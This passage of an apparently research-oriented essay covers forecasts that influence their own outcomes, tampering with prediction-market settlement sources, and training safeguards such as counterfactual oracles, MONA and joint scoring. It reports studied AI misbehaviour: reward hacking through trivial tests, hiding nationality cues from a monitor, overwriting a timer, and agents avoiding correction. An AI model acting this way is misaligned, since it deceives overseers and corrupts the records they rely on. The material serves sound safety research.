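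The scores were also much too pessimistic. White students with scores of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help from schools would produce a gap in this direction, but the estimated effect of the label is far too small to explain 45 points. That estimate applies only near the threshold, so students with very low scores might have gained more, but ordinary model error seems more likely to explain most of the gap. Without the threshold comparison, an official could easily have presented the gap as proof that the warnings worked.

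### Forecasts that prevent verdicts

A case can also end without a court decision because the parties settle. Only about 1% of civil cases in American federal courts reach a trial, and the parties' expectations help determine which ones do.

Suppose a worker sues an employer for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The worker thinks the chance of winning is 80%, so a trial is worth $70,000 to the worker after costs. The employer thinks the worker's chance is 50%, and so expects to lose $60,000 by going to trial, including costs. The worker won't accept less than $70,000 and the employer won't pay more than $60,000, so they go to trial. Now suppose both see a forecast of 65% and believe it. A trial is then worth $55,000 to the worker and would cost the employer $75,000, so both would be better off with any settlement between those amounts. In general, if both sides care only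 about money, they go to court when the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds their combined costs.

In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff report a field experiment in Mexico City's labour court that gave parties a personalised prediction of their case's outcome, calculated from past cases. The predictions doubled the settlement rate when the worker was present but made no difference when only the worker's lawyer was, which suggests that lawyers did not always pass the information on or act on it.

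If the two sides settle because of a bad forecast, no verdict will expose it. Suppose the forecast put the worker's chance of winning at 65% when the true chance was 45%. They might settle for about $65,000, when an accurate forecast would have led to about $45,000. The employer would overpay by about $20,000, and the error would not appear in the model's record.

The cases that still reach a verdict are also unrepresentative of disputes in general. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that clear-cut cases tend to settle and close ones tend to go to trial, because the parties are more likely to disagree about a close case. Suppose a model correctly predicts 95% of clear-cut cases and 60% of close ones. If 100 of each go to trial, its accuracy is 77.5%. After both sides in most disputes start consulting the model, perhaps only 10 clear-cut cases and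 90 close ones go to trial, and its accuracy falls to 63.5% even though it predicts each kind of case as well as before. By contrast, an assessor who copies a model's answers raises its measured accuracy without improving the model.

The Mexican experiment shows that forecasts can change how many disputes settle, but the claim that a model retrained on the remaining verdicts gets worse is an inference from the theory. Such a model would have few recent examples of clear-cut cases, and it might misjudge those cases if the law changed.

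### Decisions drafted with AI

AI can also influence a decision by helping to write it. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because the trial court had relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order for the judge to sign, as is common in American courts. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used AI, in which case the trial court adopted text that a model had produced for one party.

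The following month, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious factual errors, including invented quotations. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help with a draft. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

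These incidents prove that AI-generated text can get into a court's decision, but not that it changed who won. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law. In all three cases, someone on the losing side noticed the mistakes, which were unusually easy to notice because anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. A draft that cites real cases but gives too much weight to the ones favouring one side would be much harder to catch.

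Some institutions have made AI drafting part of their procedure. In 2024 the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, China, introduced a large language model system to help judges with tasks including drafting judgments. A model trained on Chinese judgments, like Kang and colleagues', could learn partly from another model's drafts if its training data included recent cases from such courts. How much this matters depends on how heavily judges edit the drafts.

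In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that resolves disputes outside the courts, began offering an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final decision.

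Human arbitrators wrote the original awards without seeing the system's drafts, so those awards are a reasonable check on the system. New awards are a weaker check because an arbitrator may leave a draft's errors in place. If the association added the new awards to the training data, the system would learn partly from its own decisions.

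## Reported cases of interference with settlement sources

Betting markets give some idea of what people do when a small change to a record is worth a lot of money. A bet may depend on one reading from one instrument, whereas the loser of a court case can appeal and an audit uses many documents.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies about a 20% chance. A contract's rules usually name a settlement source, which is the publication, sensor or price that decides the bet. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, has settled bets on battles in Ukraine using a think tank's map, bets on temperatures in Paris using an airport weather station, and bets on Bitcoin using a price combined from many exchanges.

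Some developers use the same settlements as ground truth, as Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did with Polymarket's. If someone falsifies a source, the false answer can end up in the training data.

### What a false reading is worth

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if it wins trades at 2 cents, and a bettor buys 10,000 of them for $200. If the price is fair, the expected payout is also $200. If the bettor can interfere with the source and raise the chance of winning to 80%, the expected payout becomes $8,000. Interfering is profitable if it costs less than $7,800, counting the risk of punishment.

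Heating a thermometer takes the same effort whether people have bet $1,000 or $1 million on its reading, so a source that was safe for decades can become a target because betting on it has grown. The bettor also needs other people to sell 10,000 contracts at 2 cents, and a small market may not have enough sellers.

Bettors could also try to change the event itself. France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, warns in *Prediction market platforms* that these markets can give people a financial reason to sabotage a match or commit violence. But changing a record is usually much easier. For example, one person can move a line on a map in a few minutes, without the army needed to capture a town.

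Attempts to corrupt settlement sources predate online betting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes American gambling syndicates of the 1910s and 1920s that took bets on the next day's temperature and settled them with government figures printed in newspapers. One syndicate in Albany sold 20,000 tickets a day. Gamblers in St. Louis and other cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record.

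### An insider and a map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025 Russian forces were on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, and Polymarket users had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would take it by the middle of the month. The settlement source was a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map on 15 November to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and the advance disappeared from the map after the bet resolved.

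Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some bettors stood to profit by up to 33,000%. A contract with that return costs about 0.3 cents, so traders had considered the outcome almost impossible.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and apologised for it in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), issued on 17 November. The statement did not mention betting. The next day ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. A person with knowledge of the incident told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this.

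This establishes that the edit was false and came from inside ISW, but not that whoever made it had placed a bet or taken a payment. The timing is also unclear. 404 Media puts the change just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington, while ISW puts it on the night of 15–16 November. Some bettors also suspect an earlier edit, because on 29 October ISW's map showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk while two rival maps did not. This is weak evidence, since mapmakers often disagree about front lines and bettors who lose are quick to suspect fraud.

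ISW now displays one note while its staff are editing the map and another when the day's version is final. Polymarket had already paid the winners when ISW told 404 Media that it objects to the use of its maps to settle bets and has not consented to it.

A forecaster that had given the capture of Myrnohrad a 0.3% chance would have received a Brier penalty of 0.994 for this question, but almost zero if the record had been correct. One such label among 10,000 would do little harm in training, but a steady supply would do more, particularly if the labels shared a pattern that a model could learn, such as unlikely events being recorded as having happened whenever betting was heavy.

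### An instrument at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket settled bets on Paris's daily high temperature with readings from an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped suddenly by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. On the 15th, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Bets totaled about $1.4 million over the two days, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount.

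NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 on the second jump and made a $21,398 profit. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike. The trader later deleted the account. Euronews (2026) reports that a user made almost €30,000 on the first jump. It dates the second jump to 19 April, but that was the day Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport.

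People on weather and betting forums suggested that someone had held a hairdryer or a lighter to the sensor. Nobody has proved this, but the data fit local heating. Relative humidity at the station fell sharply at about the same time, as it does when air warms without gaining moisture. A natural gust of warm, dry air could have done the same, but it would probably have reached other stations too.

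Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. According to the ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the national office for combating cybercrime. In mid-July the ANJ still described the sensors only as possibly hacked and named no suspect. On 16 July it ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website in France, mainly because the site was promoting illegal gambling. It added that the investigation had shown that the platform did not verify its users' identities.

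The interference put flights at risk as well as the bettors on the other side, because pilots and air traffic controllers use readings from the same station for take-offs and landings.

### A witness who refused

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit a forested area outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that it had struck open ground and hurt nobody. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Its rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, even if the pieces landed and did damage. Those who bet "No" would therefore win if what landed near Beit Shemesh was debris from an intercepted missile.

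*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (Fabian, 2026) reports that two strangers then emailed Fabian to ask politely for a correction, and one promised to become a good source in return. Fabian told one of them that footage showed an explosion far too large for a fragment. A fake screenshot later circulated in which Fabian appeared to promise the correction. A journalist at another outlet passed on a request from an acquaintance. The acquaintance admitted to betting on Polymarket and had offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

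Fabian then began to receive threats. A man calling himself Haim wrote that bettors stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Haim's messages set deadlines, offered money and included details about Fabian's family. Fabian did not change the report. He went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. Fabian's account does not establish who Haim was or whether the $900,000 was real.

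The bettors tried several ways of influencing the same piece of evidence. Readers often ask for corrections, and Fabian should have made one if his report had been wrong. The fake screenshot was meant to change what other people believed about the report, so it did not require his cooperation. The bribe and the threats did require it, and they failed because he refused. There is no such safeguard when the source is an instrument such as a thermometer. But Fabian also worried that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings, and a report changed that way would look like an ordinary correction.

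### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

In these three cases, the bettors needed a false record. Bettors can also change the thing that the source measures, and then the record is accurate. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports strong signs of this in bets on the price of Bitcoin.

The contract in the study pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. The settlement price combines data from many exchanges, but traders quickly close price gaps between exchanges, so a large order on the biggest one, Binance, moves the combined price too. Bitcoin's price typically changes by only 0.066% in five minutes, so an order that moves the price slightly can change the outcome if the price is close to where it started.

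Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading over the next 56 days with trading on 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket had any contracts of this type. They also had more than 60 million records of trades in the contract, which are public because Polymarket runs on a blockchain.

After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The rise was nearly four times as large in the 6% of windows where the bet was still close to even. About a tenth of the final move reversed within ten seconds, and about a quarter did in the near-even windows. Prices did not reverse this way before the launch, and they should have stayed where the late trades left them if real news had caused those trades. Most of the move lasted, however, so much of the late trading was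 probably ordinary.

The researchers then picked out the 10% of windows in which the last ten seconds were most unusual, with net trading at least 16 times the typical level earlier in the same window. They call these 1,613 windows manipulated. The table shows how often the underdog won when the late trading was in its favour.

| Favourite's chance ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins, normal windows | Underdog wins, late push in its favour |
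|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% |

These figures may overstate the effect of manipulation, because real news in the last ten seconds would also cause a burst of trading and help the side that the trading favoured. Professional traders who had sold the contract may also have been buying Bitcoin to hedge rather than to manipulate the price. Dai and colleagues argue against this explanation because such traders build up their exposure over the whole window, but the Bitcoin trades came at the very end. These traders also have almost nothing to hedge when one side is almost certain to win.

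To see who profited, the researchers looked for accounts that had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in total from them. Only 821 of about 243,000 accounts qualified. They made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, where ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and roughly broke even in the others. The profit figures do not subtract fees or whatever it cost to move the price on Binance.

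The break-even result proves little, because accounts that had merely been lucky in the manipulated windows would also have done about average elsewhere. The data also don't connect any account to a particular order on Binance, so the researchers had to infer from the profits that these accounts belonged to the manipulators.

Until August 2026 the contract settled on the price at a single instant. From 14 August Polymarket used the average over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. The unusual Binance trading largely disappeared. News about Bitcoin would have kept arriving in those ten seconds under either rule, so the drop is the most convincing evidence that the settlement rule had been attracting the trades. The researchers also identified 921 suspect accounts in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts had made $7.4 million in manipulated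 windows, and made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since accounts chosen for their past profits include lucky ones.

Dai and colleagues also propose longer contracts, which give Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so a late push is less likely to decide the bet. When Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled, late trading on Binance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. They measured this between October 2025 and February 2026, before the five-minute contract existed, so traders may not yet have learned to push the price just before settlement. Once both contracts were running, the price reversals were larger when both settled together.

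### LIBOR

Averaging helps less when the people who supply the numbers have a stake in the result. The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a set of benchmark interest rates that determined payments on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The published rate was the average of the middle half of their estimates.

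Suppose 16 banks submit estimates, so the middle eight count. If one of those eight banks raises its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stays in the middle group, the rate rises by 0.005 percentage points. A trader who receives three months' interest at this rate on $10 billion then receives $125,000 more.

From at least 2005, traders at Barclays and other banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to move them up or down, and some traders made arrangements with other banks. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to look healthier. In June 2012, American and British authorities fined Barclays about $450 million, the first big penalty. Fines for all the banks eventually totaled about $9 billion.

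An estimate of what a loan would have cost is hard to prove false, because nobody took out the loan. In July 2025 Britain's Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known trader in the Libor scandal. The trial judge had in effect told the jury that an estimate influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be genuine. The Supreme Court ruled that the jury should have decided for itself whether such an estimate was genuine.

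### How people noticed, and what they could have missed

Observers could tell that the Paris readings were false because nearby stations had stayed cool. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, was already watching the data and reported the anomaly. The map of Myrnohrad could be compared with the fighting itself, which continued after the map had shown the town's defence collapsing. There is usually no second court verdict or audit opinion to compare with the first, since one court tries the case and one firm signs the accounts.

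The interference was also noticed too late to stop the payout on Myrnohrad. Similarly, if an AI developer learns in May that a training reward in April was based on a false record, the model has already changed, and the developer has to retrain it or restore an earlier version.

The known cases are probably cruder than average, because crude interference is easier to notice. An evening jump of 5°C in 12 minutes was bound to attract attention. Warming the sensor by 0.3°C around the hottest part of the day would probably go unnoticed, yet it would change the result on 30% of days if bets settle on whole degrees and the true high is equally likely to fall anywhere within a degree. So nobody can tell from the exposed cases how often bettors interfere, or how often they succeed. The Bitcoin study has less of this problem because it covers every window, but its 10% is a cut-off the researchers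 chose, not an estimate of how common manipulation is.

The known suspects in these cases are people. The Bitcoin accounts are harder to classify because a blockchain address doesn't show whether a person or a trading program devised the strategy. Learning agents have discovered how to profit from moving a price in simulations. The model that overwrote a timer instead of speeding up a program did interfere with its own score, but the timer was part of a test and no institution relied on it. Cases involving human gamblers can't show whether an AI system would try to alter an institution's records to improve its score.

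These cases show which sources are easy to influence, and this depends less on who is trying than on what the interference requires. Heating a thermometer requires someone at the airport, and editing ISW's map required access to it. The first emails to Fabian, which asked for a correction and offered a favour, required only an email account and a plausible story about the missile.

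## Safeguards in training and scoring

Developers decide how to train and score their models, so they can sometimes remove a model's incentive to influence an outcome even when it could easily do so. Some methods use only outcomes the model could not have affected. Others let the model affect the outcome but don't reward it for doing so during training.

### Outcomes settled in advance

The simplest safeguard is to train only on outcomes that institutions settled before the model could act, as *Future-as-Label* did. This doesn't reduce accuracy at first, but the data become outdated. Once courts or lenders use the model, the developer has to exclude every outcome it may have influenced, which could soon be nearly all new outcomes if the model is widely used.

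The method also controls only the training, not what the model does afterwards. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) considers a forecaster that has learned from historical data to make its forecasts match what it expects to happen. Once people read its forecasts, it may take their reactions into account and look for a forecast that will still be accurate after publication. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) raises the worse possibility that a model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, including any effect the forecast has on the outcome. Historical data can't reveal this habit, because in those data the honest forecast also has the highest expected score.

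### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to keep collecting outcomes that a forecast can't have affected. They call it a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people see the answer. Usually they read it and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the system withholds the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. The oracle earns a reward only when nobody has read its answer, so its best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

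In the earlier example, a company's chance of default is 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecaster publishes p, and the forecaster does best under ordinary scoring by reporting 0. If the chance is 30% when nobody sees a forecast, a counterfactual oracle that reports 0 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.30 in cases where its forecast is withheld. Reporting 0.3 lowers the penalty to 0.21, the minimum, so the oracle reports 0.3. When people read that forecast, the chance of default becomes 35%, five percentage points higher than the oracle reported.

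The withholding rate determines how fast data accumulate, but it doesn't change the best answer. At 1%, an agency that makes 5,000 forecasts a year withholds about 50. It would need about a century to collect the 5,120 training outcomes that *Future-as-Label* used. Even telling a 30% default rate from a 35% one takes about 340 withheld forecasts, or nearly seven years. Withholding 10% would collect data ten times as fast, but clients would go without a forecast one time in ten.

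Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. If people saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from withheld forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For example, a company with a published forecast of 6 earned 7.8.

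The guarantee fails if people learn the answer some other way. If a developer withholds one oracle's answer and then asks a second oracle the same question, the first oracle is scored on what happens after people have read the second answer. Competing agencies would have this problem constantly. If two agencies each withhold 1% of their forecasts independently, both will withhold the forecast for the same company only once in 10,000 cases. They could agree to use one shared random draw to decide which forecasts to withhold. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the oracle's safety also depends on how the model represents the withheld case internally.

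*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that withholds answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to go without a real answer. But without real withheld cases, it is hard to check whether the system imagines them correctly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of safe answers. This stops it from writing anything persuasive but does little for institutional outcomes, where a single word such as "downgrade" can cause the predicted event. They warn against using it for questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

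### Training that ignores the forecast's own effect

Treutlein and Hudson study training in which a forecast can still influence the event, but the learner gets no credit for that influence. The gradient is the direction in which the training algorithm adjusts a forecast to improve its score. A published forecast p affects the score directly, and indirectly by changing the chance q of the event. A stop-gradient makes the algorithm treat q as a constant when calculating the adjustment.

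In the default example, a forecast of 0.3 leads to a 35% chance of default, so the algorithm raises the forecast. A forecast of 0.5 leads to a 45% chance, so the algorithm lowers it. It settles at 0.4, the honest report. An algorithm that counted the indirect effect would keep lowering the forecast to 0. The published forecast is accurate, but it doesn't show what would have happened if no forecast had been published. With the 26 companies, this method would raise the forecast of 6 to 10.5, where forecast and profit agree.

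Treutlein and Hudson prove that training with a stop-gradient converges to a fixed point if training starts close enough to that point, the steps are small, and the outcome there rises less than one-for-one with the forecast. But the protection against steering depends on the training algorithm. Training with policy gradients rewards steering again if each output's score includes that output's effect on the outcome. So does picking training settings by final score, as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments did. One remedy, decoupled approval, is to act on one output and score another, sampled independently, so that no output gets credit for what it caused.

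Removing the incentive to steer does not determine which accurate forecast training will reach. In the bank-run example, training ends at 10% or 90% depending on where it starts, as repeated retraining did. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, a forecast of 70% produces a 71.8% chance of a run, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 90%, where it is accurate and training stops changing it.

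If changing the forecast always changes the outcome by a smaller amount, there is only one self-confirming answer. A counterfactual oracle also has only one best answer, because it is scored only on answers that nobody reads, and these can't affect the outcome. In other cases, someone has to choose between accurate forecasts on other grounds. This choice is easy when forecasting a bank run, but harder when either of two ratings of a company would be accurate, since the company's lenders and competitors may prefer different ones.

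### Rewards that the system cannot rewrite

Everitt and colleagues propose remedies for systems that act and might change their own reward function. In current-reward optimisation, the system evaluates every future it considers with the reward function it has today, so a plan to change the function gets no credit for rewards that only the new function would give.

This can make a system resist correction. In the grid world where the reward mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, an agent that foresees that the user's correction would stop it from collecting rocks will avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues instead propose an agent that plans as if it would keep pursuing its current reward whatever happened. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles that switch the rewards, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

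The proof for this second agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is reasonable if the reward function is a program on a private server, but not if it is an accounting standard, because lenders and managers act on the standard too. Suppose a looser standard would lead banks to lend more to a company. The loans might improve the company's finances even by today's standard, so its bookkeeping system could still gain from lobbying for the looser one.

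Everitt and colleagues' other approach, uninfluenceable learning, lets a system anticipate corrections and plan for them. In one version, the system treats the developer's intended goal as an unknown fact and human feedback as evidence about it. The system then gains nothing by misleading an auditor, because feedback it has corrupted provides little evidence about the goal. But the developer has to specify how feedback relates to the goal, and can't learn this from data, because nobody observes the goal directly. A system might also seek evidence in objectionable ways, such as interrogating the user.

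In another version, the system uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. A bookkeeping system might aim for accounts that the auditor would have approved after seeing the plain ledgers and no memos. It would need a good model of the auditor. It might also ignore a genuine correction that the auditor would not have made in the imagined audit.

Everitt and colleagues support these remedies with proofs and worked examples, but leave building and testing practical algorithms to later work. An agent could also keep its reward function intact and feed it false records. To address this, Everitt and colleagues propose basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs accurately.

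### Leaving one route out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises several of these ideas. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberately manipulating it could easily do harm. The paper's examples include people's political beliefs and the market price of an asset. Training scores each action as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under some default behaviour. The action therefore gets credit only for effects that don't come from changing the delicate part.

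In one illustration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person would stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. It can still adapt to what has happened, so it takes the short path if the person falls in by accident.

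The researchers also used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site and treated users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted less, accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because it is built into the simulation, and even random recommendations caused some. So the method makes a system safe only if the delicate part can withstand unintended influence.

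For an audit, a designer could treat the auditor's judgement as delicate. The AI would then get no reward for persuading the auditor with a misleading memo, but it would also get none for writing a clear memo that helped the auditor understand a difficult estimate. The designer also needs a correct causal diagram. When effects play out over several steps, experiments alone can't measure how much of an effect came through each causal path. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate this because they controlled the simulation, but a developer would have no comparable simulation of an audit firm.

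### Approval instead of outcomes

A bookkeeping system might arrange misleading records in March so that an auditor approves the accounts in December. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method to prevent multi-step schemes like this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, made without seeing the results. The system would then get no credit for the March records from the auditor's approval in December, and the overseer would approve them only if they looked like good records in March.

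In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. It earned more reward than a model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the difference is weak evidence of how large it would be in normal use.

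Another experiment was closer to an institution's work. The model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always indicated it. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, even though the monitor found almost no mentions of it.

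The model had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English teacher's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh teacher's, although the figures were identical. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. A model trained with MONA was unaffected by the change and reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

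MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary, the hidden hints came back. The researchers suggest a prediction market could fail the same way, because traders might notice that a summary would lead to a high reward and bid up its price without revealing why.

MONA also doesn't prevent a scheme that takes a single step, such as one misleading memo that persuades the overseer. And it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring first. In an audit, MONA would also make the system learn from an overseer's judgement instead of the auditor's opinion at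 every step before the last.

### Scoring experts against each other

If a forecast affects the outcome only through one person's decision, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each option, so that each forecast already takes the decision into account. But an expert can still misreport to influence the choice. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, every scoring rule that treats all options and outcomes alike will sometimes give a single expert this incentive.

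Hudson repeats their numerical example, which could describe a lender choosing between two rescue plans for a company. The company has a 50% chance of surviving under plan A and 25% under plan B. If the expert reports these chances honestly, the lender picks plan A and the expert's expected log-score penalty is 0.69. If the expert falsely puts plan A's chance at 20%, the lender picks plan B. The expected penalty then falls to 0.56 because the outcome is easier to predict, even though the company is half as likely to survive.

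Hudson's solution is to use at least two experts and give each one its own score minus the average of the others'. An easily predicted outcome then helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering toward it. Suppose the lender goes by the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan. If one expert puts plan A at 20% and the other honestly says 50%, the lender still chooses A, and the dishonest expert scores 0.22 less than the honest one. If one expert exaggerates plan B to 60%, the lender chooses B, and that expert scores 0.25 less than an honest rival. Hudson proves that the lender picks the better plan in every equilibrium. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all options alike, all outcomes alike and all experts alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve this.

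Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Training deliberately let each model benefit from its influence on the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became better at forecasting the chosen actions but worse across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts across all actions and the decision-maker's results improved. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. One version, which compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model, did this faster than simply removing the incentive to manipulate.

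The experts could collude. If both agree to put plan A at 20%, the lender picks plan B and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest. A small payment from someone who prefers plan B could therefore be enough to secure the agreement. Either expert could still gain 0.22 by breaking it and reporting 50%, but two copies of the same model might not compete in this way.

The proofs also assume that all the experts know the true probabilities, so they don't cover experts with different information. If both experts sincerely underrate plan A, the lender never tries it, so no outcome exposes their shared mistake. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can strengthen experts' incentive to be honest about other acceptable options by sometimes choosing one at random.

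Joint scoring could suit a bail hearing, where a judge could ask what is likely to happen if the defendant goes home and if the defendant stays in jail. It can't help anyone forecast the judge's ruling, because a forecast that already assumes the ruling is useless. It also fits credit ratings poorly, because a rating affects a company through the separate decisions of many lenders and investors.

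### Separating advice from the adviser's score

Suppose several AI systems advise an institution, which acts on their reports and later rewards them for good advice. Della Penna (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that an adviser's report should be able to influence the institution's decision but not the label that determines that adviser's reward. Under this July 2026 proposal, called settlement factorization, the institution can use every report to make its decision. A separate process then produces each adviser's label from evidence outside that adviser's report, such as hidden tests, later audits or other advisers' reports.

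The separation may be imperfect, for example because the evaluator sees traces of the report. Let ε be the most that the probability of any set of labels can differ from its value under full separation, and let L be the range of possible payments. Della Penna proves that this leakage reduces the advantage of honest advice by at most 2Lε. If payments run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the advantage shrinks by at most 0.10, so honesty remains the best policy if it would beat every alternative by more than 0.10 under full separation. An adviser with its own interest in the decision, such as a supplier hoping for a contract, needs a larger margin.

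A larger reward can outweigh an AI's interest in the decision, but it doesn't solve leakage, because it increases the gains from corrupting the label and from honesty in the same proportion. If honest advice has an advantage of 0.15 and ε is 0.08, leakage can reduce that advantage by 0.16, and no increase in the reward restores the guarantee. Random audits can restore it. If the institution uses the fully separated process in a randomly chosen half of cases, the effective leakage falls to 0.04 and the possible loss to 0.08, which is below the 0.15 advantage.

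The paper also shows why paying everyone for a shared result can fail. In its example, two groups of advisers each vote on a different fact, and the institution combines the two majority answers. Each group has 21 advisers, who are each right 70% of the time. One adviser's vote changes the group's answer only when the other 20 are tied, so if pay runs from 0 to 1, honest reporting earns at most about 0.03 more than false reporting. Paying each adviser for matching the majority of the others in its group raises the difference to about 0.37, but it also pays advisers for agreeing on a mistake.

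One theorem shows that every payment scheme counts as settlement factorization with some amount of leakage. This includes schemes in which advisers grade themselves, where leakage can be total, so the theorem does not guarantee any limit on leakage.

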